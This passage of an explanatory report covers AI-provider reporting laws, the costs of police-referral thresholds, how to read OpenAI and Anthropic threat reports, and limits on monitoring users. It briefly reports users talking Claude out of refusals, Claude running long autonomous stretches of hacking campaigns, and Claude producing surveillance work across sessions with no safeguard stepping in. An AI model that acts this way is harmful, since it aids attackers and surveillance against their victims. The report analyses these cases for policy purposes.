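The court must also decide whether to hear the cases. OpenAI argued that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses are. The families replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating separately, and OpenAI is challenging an order for documents in court there, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

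### What the law requires, permits and proposes

Some reporting laws cover crimes by users, and others cover dangerous failures of AI models. A company could therefore be required to report a model that escaped its control but not a user who was planning a murder.

In the United States, a provider's clearest duty to report users involves child sexual abuse. A provider that learns of apparent abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The law doesn't require the provider to search for the material. NCMEC reviews each report and sends it to the police. Canada has its own reporting law.

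No similar US federal law requires providers to report planned violence, but the Stored Communications Act allows them to report it. The act generally bars the services it covers from disclosing the contents of users' messages. One exception lets a provider disclose those contents to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI (2026) uses almost the same test in its policy on government requests, which allows disclosure without a warrant or other legal process in such an emergency.

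It is unclear whether the act covers chatbots. In her December ruling, Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to keep documents secret, so the question could easily come up again. If the act doesn't apply, OpenAI could disclose users' conversations without relying on the emergency exception, though its own policies and other privacy laws would still limit it.

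California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it, and some cases where a model deceives its own developer. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

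SB 53 could cover a terrorist attack that killed hundreds of people with a biological weapon a model had helped to design, but it would not cover a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers broadly similar incidents but gives developers 72 hours to report them.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for harm. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. These include incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a person's death. A killing that followed harmful advice from a model might therefore count, but the developer would report it only after the death.

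Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty to warn the police. A hosting service must promptly inform the police or a judicial authority if it learns of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The threat doesn't have to be imminent.

A hosting service stores information for its users at their request. A chatbot stores users' messages and files, but it also writes replies, and lawyers have not settled whether a private conversation with one falls under Article 18. OpenAI publishes yearly reports under the Digital Services Act, so it evidently accepts that the act covers some of its business.

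Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, is still a proposal. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a parliamentary committee will consider amendments in the new year. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and then direct the user to a crisis service with a human available to talk.

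The bill does not directly require companies to call the police. They would have to disclose their criteria for doing so, "if any", how many notifications they made, and which agencies they notified. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. Companies would give a new regulator the details of individual cases, but the public version would omit them. The government could also add requirements by regulation, which might in principle include a duty to report.

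Much of the traffic from software developers would probably fall outside the bill. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), the bill covers chatbots that converse like a person and can simulate a human relationship. A program that sends Claude a spreadsheet through the API doesn't fit that description, though a companion app built on Claude might.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | What a provider has to do, or may do | Does it cover a user's crime? |
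|---|---|---|---|
| US child-abuse reporting law | Required | Report apparent abuse material to NCMEC | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Required of hosting services; unclear for chatbots | Tell the authorities about suspected threats to life or safety | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Required | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Only if the model contributes to a catastrophe |
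| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required for the most capable models | Report serious incidents involving the model | Possibly, if the model contributed to serious harm |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Rarely, as in California |
| US Stored Communications Act | Permitted, if the act applies | Disclose messages in an emergency | Yes, but disclosure is voluntary |
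| Canada's Bill C-34 | Proposed | Interrupt the user, and disclose police-referral criteria and numbers | Yes, but with no direct duty to tell the police |

British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

### What a lower threshold costs

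A provider that lowers its threshold for referrals will report more attackers to the police, but also many more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose that ten of a provider's users will attempt a serious attack this year, and that the police stop half of the attackers they hear about. The provider is choosing between three referral rules.

| Invented rule: refer users who mention | Users referred | Future attackers among them | Attacks prevented, on average | Referrals per attack prevented |
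|---|---|---|---|---|
| A target, a method and a date | 100 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| A credible threat, even without details | 1,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 400 |
| Any wish to hurt someone | 20,000 | 9 | 4.5 | About 4,400 |

The last column understates how many more referrals a looser rule needs to prevent each additional attack. Moving from the first rule to the second adds 900 referrals and prevents 1.5 more attacks, or 600 referrals per attack. Moving from the second to the third adds 19,000 referrals and prevents two more attacks, or 9,500 per attack.

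Many people would accept 600 careful police checks to prevent a school shooting. But whether the checks are justified depends partly on what they involve, since a phone call from a trained officer does much less harm than an armed raid. Under the second rule, 995 of the 1,000 people referred would never have attacked anybody.

The loosest rule could even prevent fewer attacks than the middle one. If each check takes ten hours, 20,000 referrals would take 200,000 hours, or more than 100 officers working full-time for a year. Suppose the police have time for only 2,000 checks and can't tell which referrals are the most dangerous. On average, they would reach about one of the nine attackers and prevent about 0.45 attacks, compared with 2.5 under the middle rule. A provider can reduce this problem by ranking its referrals, but only if its reviewers can tell which threats are serious.

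### The numbers companies publish

OpenAI doesn't appear to publish how many violent users it refers to the police, so outsiders can't replace the invented figures with real ones. For child abuse, however, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for January to June 2026, about 700 a day. The number of users reported was probably lower, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same person or the same piece of content.

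OpenAI also counts emergency requests, in which the authorities contact the company first. It received ten in the second half of 2025 and 28 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI disclosed data for only one of the first ten. It may have found that most of the requests didn't describe a real emergency, or it may have had no matching data. These figures don't show how often OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative.

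The number of referrals would be more useful alongside their outcomes. If the police told a provider which referrals had involved a real danger, its reviewers could learn which warning signs matter. They would still need to allow for attacks that the police prevented, because a referral that ends without charges might be either a false alarm or a success.

### Should reporting be mandatory?

Supporters of regulation can argue that AI companies already read people's conversations and decide whom to report. Taylor Owen, an academic who advises the Canadian government on online safety, told Osman that this monitoring is unregulated, and that the public doesn't know who uses the information or on what terms. A law could at least make the rules public and apply them to every large provider.

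Companies may also have reasons to stay silent. A provider that reports its users could lose customers to one that doesn't, and the people in danger usually don't know that a warning sign exists. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026) cites a May Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees raised alarms about the company's failure to report violent threats. When employees disagree with their company's reporting rule, the public has some reason to want a say in it.

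Child-abuse reporting shows that companies can meet a legal duty to report on a large scale. However, a violent message is usually much weaker evidence of a crime than a known abuse image. NCMEC also reviews child-abuse reports before they reach the police, and no comparable national clearing house exists for threats of violence. A mandatory system for reporting threats would probably need one to avoid sending every doubtful case straight to local police.

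Opponents of Canada's Bill C-34 expect companies to report too much. The bill allows penalties of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. In the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, argues that the size of the penalty and the bill's unclear duties will lead companies to send false alarms to the police to protect themselves.

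This objection is stronger against a duty to report than against C-34 as it stands. The bill would penalise a company for failing to interrupt a dangerous conversation, and calling the police would not satisfy that requirement. But if a law punished companies for every threat they missed and never for a false alarm, they would have good reason to report almost everyone. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by protecting companies that reasonably decide not to report.

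Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary who supports regulating chatbots, told Osman that any threshold in law would have to be very narrow. She warned that a badly chosen one could expose intimate conversations at the slightest suspicion, or fail to prevent another attack like Tumbler Ridge.

Privacy is a separate objection that applies even if every report is accurate. Police usually need a judge's permission to read someone's private messages, but they may not need it when a company reports the messages voluntarily or under a legal duty. Geist (2026), a law professor, recalls that an earlier Canadian plan for online safety drew wide criticism for encouraging companies to monitor users and report them quickly to the police. The government later added privacy safeguards, and Geist warns that extending the law to chatbots could undo them. In its review of C-34, the Department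 of Justice (2026) lists the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects.

Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of parliament, has proposed that a judge decide when the authorities can get personal information. That would give users an independent check, but it might take too long if an attack is hours away. A compromise could let a company send a name and a short warning immediately, and have a judge decide whether the police can read the rest of the conversation.

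The hardest objection to answer is that reporting may stop people from talking about violent thoughts. A teenager who is frightened by them might ask a chatbot for help because it feels private. If she expects the police to come, she may say nothing, and the chatbot cannot calm her down or direct her to a counsellor. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, argues more broadly that governments tend to give privacy less weight after terrible events.

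The history of *Tarasoff* provides some evidence that discouraging people from speaking openly is dangerous. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states that adopted duty-to-warn laws for therapists at different times. He estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment or said less, or because therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study, and states differ in many ways that can affect murder rates. A chatbot is also a poor substitute for a therapist, so it might do less harm if people are less honest with one.

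There are alternatives to police referral. In some sensitive cases, OpenAI may contact other people better placed to help. C-34's interruption rule is also meant to connect users with a human being without giving their names to the police. Such measures would suit many people in distress, but they offer little protection against someone who has decided to kill and doesn't want help.

On the evidence so far, requiring companies to publish their criteria and referral numbers is easier to justify than requiring them to report users. Publishing this information would do little damage to users' trust and would give lawmakers some of the figures they need to choose a threshold. A narrow duty to report clear threats against identifiable people might still be worthwhile, because most responsible companies would presumably report those anyway and the law would mainly affect the ones that didn't.

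### Hackers and foreign governments

When a user is breaking into a company's computers, the provider should usually contact the victim first. The victim's security team can cancel stolen passwords and disconnect machines immediately, while the attack may be over before a police investigation has properly started.

Providers often contact national cybersecurity agencies next. These agencies can warn other likely victims and compare the attack with cases they already know. The police take longer because they have to identify the hackers and collect evidence for a trial, and they may never be able to arrest suspects in another country. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic didn't say which authorities it had told.

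Reports of propaganda are often most useful to the social media companies that host the posts, since they can remove the fake accounts. During an election, the provider might also tell the officials who run it. An urgent call to the police would make sense if the campaign encouraged an attack on particular people, but not just because a foreign company had written misleading articles.

The local police would be the wrong people to tell about some state operations. In February 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Reporting such a user to the Chinese police might warn the people behind the operation. Anthropic could hardly have relied on Mali's intelligence service to investigate a surveillance system that the service was using. In cases like these, the provider can instead tell the government of the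 country under attack, the provider's own government or the operation's targets.

A warning to a dissident could matter more than a report to any government, but it may be hard to deliver safely. The provider might have only a name from a surveillance file, and a message to the wrong address could alert the people watching her. Human rights groups may have a safer way to reach her.

Few of the laws described above would require a report about an ordinary hack. A campaign like GTG-1002 would probably fall far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception might cover an attack on a hospital, where patients could die, but not the theft of a shop's customer list. A provider can still share many indicators of compromise without revealing anybody's conversation, so it can send out a warning well before investigators know who the hackers are.

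## What published threat reports show and how to read them

Most of what the public knows about misuse of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini comes from reports that their developers chose to publish. These reports can be very informative about how a particular operation worked, but they are much weaker evidence of how common misuse is or how fast it is growing.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

The last column of the table covers anything an outsider could look up, such as a server address or the name of a fake think tank.

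| Publisher and date | Cases | Kinds of misuse | What outsiders could look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, February 2024 | 5 | State hacking | Names of known hacking groups |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | 5 | Covert influence | Varied by case |
| OpenAI, August and October 2024 | More than 20 disrupted since January | Covert influence, hacking | Varied by case |
| OpenAI, February 2025 to February 2026 (four reports) | 10 in June 2025 | Hacking, scams, job fraud, covert influence | Varied by case |
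| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | Covert influence | Screenshots of posts, hashtags |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 1 | Covert influence | Names of a website and Telegram channels |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 1 | Distillation | No technical evidence |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2 | Covert influence | Name of a fake research centre |
| Anthropic, March, August and November 2025 | 1 in November | Influence for hire, hacking | No indicators in November |
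| Anthropic, June 2026 | 832 accounts | Hacking | Nothing, because the data is anonymous |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | About 40 | Seven areas, from hacking to biology | Indicators for many hacking and influence cases, none for distillation accounts |
| Google, January and November 2025 | Surveys of many groups | State hacking, covert influence, malware | Names of malware families in November |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | 1 | Hacking through hotel Wi-Fi | A description of the method |

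Google and Microsoft also run security businesses that track hackers across many customers, so what they publish about AI is often part of wider work on malware.

The case counts don't show a trend in misuse because the reports differ in scope. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) counted every operation OpenAI had disrupted that year. OpenAI described ten cases in June 2025 and only two in June 2026, but by then it had started publishing shorter reports on a single subject.

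Companies also leave out indicators for different reasons. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries from its biology cases because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. It did publish a sample of the web addresses for the French advertising agency's fake news sites, along with an identifier that all the sites shared.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

The closest thing to a survey is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which studies accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose 832 accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to the catalogue. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, with a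 median of 16 techniques per account.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines in a victim's network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of these hackers used Claude to build and hide their tools. Far fewer used it to move around inside a network they had broken into, which requires deciding what to do based on what they find there.

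Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. A traditional risk formula multiplies its components, so someone who built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding them keeps such a case from being overlooked. A high score therefore means that a case deserves attention but does not predict that an attack will succeed.

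The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The hackers behind GTG-1002, the espionage campaign from November 2025, received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its operators had connected the techniques so that Claude could carry out long stretches of an attack by itself.

The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They conclude that more hackers are using AI, but they published only shares of a sample, which could rise even if the total were falling.

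A sample of banned accounts overrepresents the kinds of misuse the provider is best at catching. Suppose 1,000 hackers use a model to write malware and another 1,000 use it only to explore networks they have already entered. If the provider catches 60% of the malware writers and 20% of the explorers, malware writers will make up 75% of the banned accounts, even though they are half of the hackers. The 67.3% in Anthropic's study could be too high for this reason, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

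Choosing accounts with detailed records may have distorted the sample further. Four-fifths of the selected accounts misused Claude Code, which probably leaves a fuller record than a short chat. The study also treats each account as one actor, although one person can run many accounts, as the Bangladeshi propagandist did with 29.

Guru and colleagues call using Claude to move through a victim's network the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. Accounts that did this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. This is one of the main findings, but it may be partly circular because the scoring already gives such techniques extra weight. The researchers tested for a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking barely changed, but they describe no such test for the techniques.

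Verizon used 11 months of this data in its 2026 report on data breaches. Similar figures there are not independent confirmation.

### Has AI closed the skill gap?

In October 2025, OpenAI found that criminals and hackers were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. CyberScoop saw this as part of a long-running pattern. Less than a year later, Anthropic said that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed groups and individual hackers.

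These claims conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI was describing the attackers' methods and Anthropic was describing how much labour the attacks take. Anthropic agrees that the attacks used familiar methods, namely stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, but says one person can now attack dozens of victims at once. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which examined reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, similarly concluded that attackers mostly use models to work faster and rarely for novel attacks.

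Better models probably explain part of the change. According to the same paper, in June 2025 OpenAI had seen attackers only beginning to research AI-driven break-ins. By July 2026, a language model had carried out an entire ransomware operation in a documented case, JadePuffer. Someone had also used a freely available agent framework to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously.

Case selection also explains some of the difference. In most of the hacking operations Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while only 6.5% of the 832 accounts used Claude to move through a victim's network. The two periods overlap by only about four months, so some of the difference may be real growth. But Anthropic picked the September cases because they were the most notable it had found, and warned that they "aren't typical misuse". Anyone who took them as typical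 would badly overestimate how many hackers work this way.

A skill gap is also hard to define. Anthropic uses the word *uplift* for how much more harm somebody can do with AI than without it, and judges this by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Its investigators can see what a group did with Claude, but they have to estimate what the same people would have managed alone. Some already had relevant skills. The GTG-10007 operators included computing students, and the people building weapons software had expertise in the hardware before they used Claude. A controlled test would give comparable people the same task with and without AI, but investigators can't run one on real criminals.

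The rise in risk scores is better evidence of change than the contrast between the two companies' reports, because Anthropic scored every account by the same method. Attackers are probably handing more of their work to AI, but it is still unclear how many are doing so.

### How far influence operations spread

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 before he joined OpenAI. The scale measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

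| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread to real communities | The Kenyan tweets |
| 2 | Several platforms, but still no spread to real communities | The French agency's fake news sites |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences | The International Burke Institute |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | Russian propaganda on Central African radio |
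| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a change in policy or other concrete action, or to calls for violence | None of the cases here |

Most operations score low for impact. None of the five cases in OpenAI's May 2024 report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, rose above Category 2. OpenAI did not report any high-impact campaigns until October 2026, when it rated Dark Clark a 5 and an Iranian operation a 4, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen news outlets, but readers often ignored the articles.

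The two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report are more typical. Most of their posts drew little or no response, so OpenAI put the activity in Category 1. In "Data Center Bandwagon", the accounts that complained about electricity prices posted comments and cartoons on X, next to links to genuine news stories. The operators of "Tech and Tariffs" produced cartoons attacking US trade policy and specified that these should show President Trump but never Xi Jinping.

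A set of fake X accounts targeted OpenAI itself, falsely claiming that hackers had obtained their ChatGPT data. None of these claims appeared to have been generated with ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to rely on public behaviour to connect the accounts to the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign. The fake accounts had reposted the campaign's material, and accounts from both sets had quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours of each other.

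The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 was far more elaborate. Its International Burke Institute had a website, a list of supposed experts that included Noam Chomsky, and a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

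The effort attracted very few readers to the institute. Typical social media posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3. ChatGPT had written the promotional posts but none of the articles on the site, so the case is also weak evidence of what AI can do for propaganda.

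A provider can easily misjudge a campaign's reach because it sees what the campaign writes more clearly than who reads it. In 2024, OpenAI put the Russian campaign Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers, including the French agency VIGINUM, later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material to the sites. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category 2. The campaign's main X account for Africa had 172 followers.

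Ratings from different companies are not always comparable. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi fake-news operation a 3 because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence of a wider audience. The operation would be a 2 under OpenAI's description of the categories.

A low rating also doesn't rule out harm. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude talk to his contacts, some of them inside Iran. They also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people there. Anthropic rated the operation a 2, which is reasonable for its reach, but the rating doesn't measure the danger to the people profiled.

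### How long operations ran

Few reports date an operation's start, discovery and end, but some cases allow rough limits.

| Operation | What the dates show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking hacker with stolen API keys | The campaign ran for a month | When Anthropic noticed it |
| Russian team building software for a drone swarm | It began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic stopped it by the end of August | The exact date of the ban |
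| Former Sputnik editor targeting Moldova | Active before the election of 28 September 2025; banned in December or later | How much later |
| International Burke Institute | Website registered in February 2025; report published in August 2026 | When the operators began using ChatGPT |
| Dark Clark | A false video was circulating by March 2026; report published in October | When OpenAI banned the accounts |
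| Stop News | OpenAI exposed it in October 2024 and again in October 2025 | How soon the operators returned after the first ban |

Speed mattered most in the Moldovan case. The editor had spread fabricated claims about the country's president before the vote, and Anthropic's ban came at least nine weeks after the vote. The ban may still have prevented later propaganda.

The age of an operation can overstate how long a provider failed to detect it. The Burke Institute's website was 18 months old when OpenAI published its findings, but its operators may have started using ChatGPT only near the end of that period. Estimates can also be too short if the provider has already deleted the earliest requests.

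An average duration calculated from published cases would probably be too short. Suppose ten operations begin in January, and the provider stops six after two months but hasn't found the other four by December. A report published then would give an average of two months, although four operations had already lasted nearly a year.

### Objections and replies

The most basic weakness of these reports is that they lack a denominator. Anthropic publishes its total number of bans, but it hasn't said how many were serious enough for its investigators to examine, or how many it examined and cleared. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether a longer report reflects more misuse, a larger team of investigators or more willingness to publish.

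Missed cases are even harder to count. Anthropic discloses some failures, including one of the Chinese police cases, in which Claude kept producing surveillance work over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. But Anthropic knows about that failure because it eventually caught the user.

Companies may also benefit from what they choose to reveal. OpenAI needs data centres, and in June 2026 it reported a China-linked campaign against them in the US. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) said the company was echoing recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. But OpenAI also said that concern about energy prices was legitimate and that the campaign hadn't shifted public opinion.

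People can easily overlook that qualification in political debate. FDD (2026) cited OpenAI's findings alongside Senator Tom Cotton's request that the Justice Department investigate China-linked propagandists who sought to turn Americans against data centres. The chair of a House committee had raised similar concerns with the Trump administration. An investigation might well be justified, but a Category 1 campaign is very weak evidence that foreigners are responsible for Americans' objections to a data centre near their homes.

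Anthropic has an interest in these reports too, since a frightening attack makes its model look powerful. One security consultant dismissed its GTG-1002 report, which included no indicators, as "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* defends these reports. It compares them to the alerts that companies in the same industry have long sent each other about new threats, and argues that too many organisations pay them little attention. A bank's security team can use a description of an AI-run attack to improve its defences without knowing how common such attacks are. This is a good argument for publishing individual cases, but it doesn't address the complaint about missing indicators.

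Some published findings are also awkward for the companies. OpenAI publicly lowered its rating of Stop News, and Anthropic described how users had talked Claude out of refusals. A company interested only in advertising would probably have left these findings out, so including them makes the surrounding details more believable. Readers still can't tell what else a company left out.

Outside evidence sometimes supports a provider's attribution. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and traced it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a surveillance company. Forbidden Stories had described a very similar S2T product in 2023, using a brochure from leaked Colombian military files. Anthropic's investigators had probably read that story, so it may have influenced their attribution, but the brochure itself existed years before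 the account.

Readers should also be careful about penalising the companies that publish most. A provider that reports forty cases can look more dangerous than one that reports none, even though the second may not be looking for misuse. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists OpenAI's threat reports as part of an assessment of AI companies. Such assessments give companies some reason to publish, but they would be more useful if they also rewarded companies for publishing denominators and indicators.

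### A checklist for judging a threat report

1. How did the provider choose the cases? The most striking ones can show what is possible, but they can't show what is usual.
2. What is the total? "Twenty operations" means little without the number of accounts the provider screened, investigated and cleared.
3. Which conclusion does each piece of evidence support? Proof that an account broke the rules may say nothing about who paid for the work.
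4. Could the provider see the result, or only the preparation? Operators exaggerate. A Turkish company's election-manipulation software recorded millions of views for a Malaysian official, and Anthropic could not verify them.
5. What could the same people have done without AI? Look for evidence of their earlier skill and output.
6. Can outsiders look anything up, and has anyone confirmed the case with separate evidence?
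7. When did the operation start, when did the provider notice it, and when did it end? If only the publication date is available, the report can't show how quickly the provider acted.
8. Does the provider gain if people believe the report? If so, give more weight to details that others can check or that embarrass the company, and less to its policy recommendations.
9. Has the provider corrected earlier reports? A revised rating is usually a better sign than a record with no admitted mistakes.

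## Limiting what providers read, keep and hand over

Investigators can describe a scammer's methods in detail because they can read what the scammer typed. The same access could let them read a patient's questions about cancer or a company's unreleased plans. A court can also order a provider to hand over whatever it has stored. Limits on monitoring reduce these risks, but some limits make misuse harder to find.

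### Who may read a conversation

OpenAI lets a limited number of employees and outside contractors read chats from ChatGPT and its other consumer services to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters or improve its models. Users can opt out of having their chats read for model improvement, but not for abuse investigations. OpenAI trains the people who have access and logs each time they open a user's content.

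Anthropic's rule for consumer accounts is narrower. Its employees can't open a conversation unless the user shares it as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage rules. For enforcement, only designated Trust and Safety staff may read it, and only if they need to.

Under both rules, the company decides when a review is necessary. Because misuse is rare, many of the conversations that reviewers open will probably be harmless. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that lets Anthropic use flagged conversations to improve its models and safety systems, even if the user has opted out of training. If a classifier wrongly flags a novelist's murder scene, the novelist's opt-out could therefore stop applying to that conversation.

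Staff access is also a security risk. In 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with spying for Saudi Arabia and accused one of looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts. Access logs can reveal this kind of misuse if somebody checks them. For its strongest models, Anthropic offers eligible organisations audit logs of access to their data, so they can check some of this access themselves.

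Consumers mostly get a general warning. OpenAI tells them not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want someone to review. The warning is clear, but it is hard to follow for someone who wants advice about an illness. Neither company's consumer policy promises to tell users when a reviewer has opened their conversation.

Large businesses have more bargaining power. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention. Less than three months later, Anthropic announced the system that lets customers keep the data themselves, which it designed with more than 100 of them. Consumers still have no equivalent, so business data may get stronger protection than consumers' private conversations.

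### When monitoring becomes intelligence gathering

A classifier flags conversations based on their content, but Anthropic's 30-day sweep of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" apparently started with who the users were. It turned up mostly ordinary civilian science. Anthropic hasn't named the states or explained how it chose the institutions. It described the sweep alongside its biology cases, so the sweep may have covered only the life sciences.

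Anthropic had a reason to examine these users, because it had found that researchers linked to such states routinely hid their location to use Claude. But it could have banned them for that without cataloging their research. By cataloging it, Anthropic presumably learned about the work of many scientists whose only violation was of a rule about where they could use Claude.

The distillation investigations raised a different problem. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had sent their own customers' conversations to Claude, probably without telling them. These people had never chosen to deal with Anthropic, yet its investigators saw some of their most sensitive material:

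- A user whom Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military had uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to track one person.
- An employee of a Chinese technology company had shared the specifications, organisational structure and strategic aims of its flagship AI programme.
- An IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency had exposed working credentials for a government database.
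- Hundreds of Xiaomi's users, writing in at least a dozen languages, had included names, contact details or company data.

Investigators needed to read some of this to establish that the requests came from real customers. Publishing examples also helped show that the three companies were mishandling people's data. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it warned any of the people affected, deleted their material or passed any of it to a government. It says only that, across its cases, it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

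One way to distinguish misuse detection from intelligence gathering is by what the provider intends to do with its findings. It is protecting its service if it will use them to block a request, ban an account or improve a classifier, and gathering intelligence if it mainly wants to tell a government what a foreign laboratory is working on. The sweep seems to have done some of both. Anthropic used its biology cases to explain why classifiers need support from trusted-user programmes, but it also offered such findings as early insight for policymakers and, in extreme cases, law enforcement.

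Anthropic argues in its defence that AI providers see threats that governments and international bodies can't. The scientist who had Claude keep the description of toxins vague in progress reports is a good example, because an outsider would have learned less from the finished reports than from the conversation. Even a small chance of early warning of a pandemic could justify reading a lot of ordinary science.

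This defence has no obvious limit, because almost any foreign ministry or arms company that uses a chatbot will reveal something another government would like to know. Intelligence agencies may also spy on foreigners, but in democracies legislators, inspectors or courts usually oversee them, while a provider is bound mainly by its own policies. Chinese providers could use the same argument to justify searching their American users' conversations.

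A provider could keep most of the benefit of sweeping whole institutions' traffic by limiting sweeps to a few catastrophic dangers, requiring approval from outside the investigations team, and deleting unrelated findings. It would still miss some threats that nobody had thought to list.

### What governments and courts can demand

US police usually seek a *warrant* to read stored conversations, which requires persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. They can often get a customer's name or email address with a subpoena, which is much easier to obtain. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses content. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, lists subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants as possible grounds for disclosure, but the FBI got a warrant when it wanted a suspect's Grok prompts.

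The law behind this practice is less settled. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for prompts and answers. Courts have long treated messages between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, although no human is on the other end. But Judge Corley ruled in December that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

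If it doesn't apply, users have to rely on the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable government searches. The main obstacle is the *third-party doctrine*, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) traces the doctrine to a 1976 decision about bank records. The Supreme Court limited it in 2018 by protecting 127 days of a suspect's phone location records.

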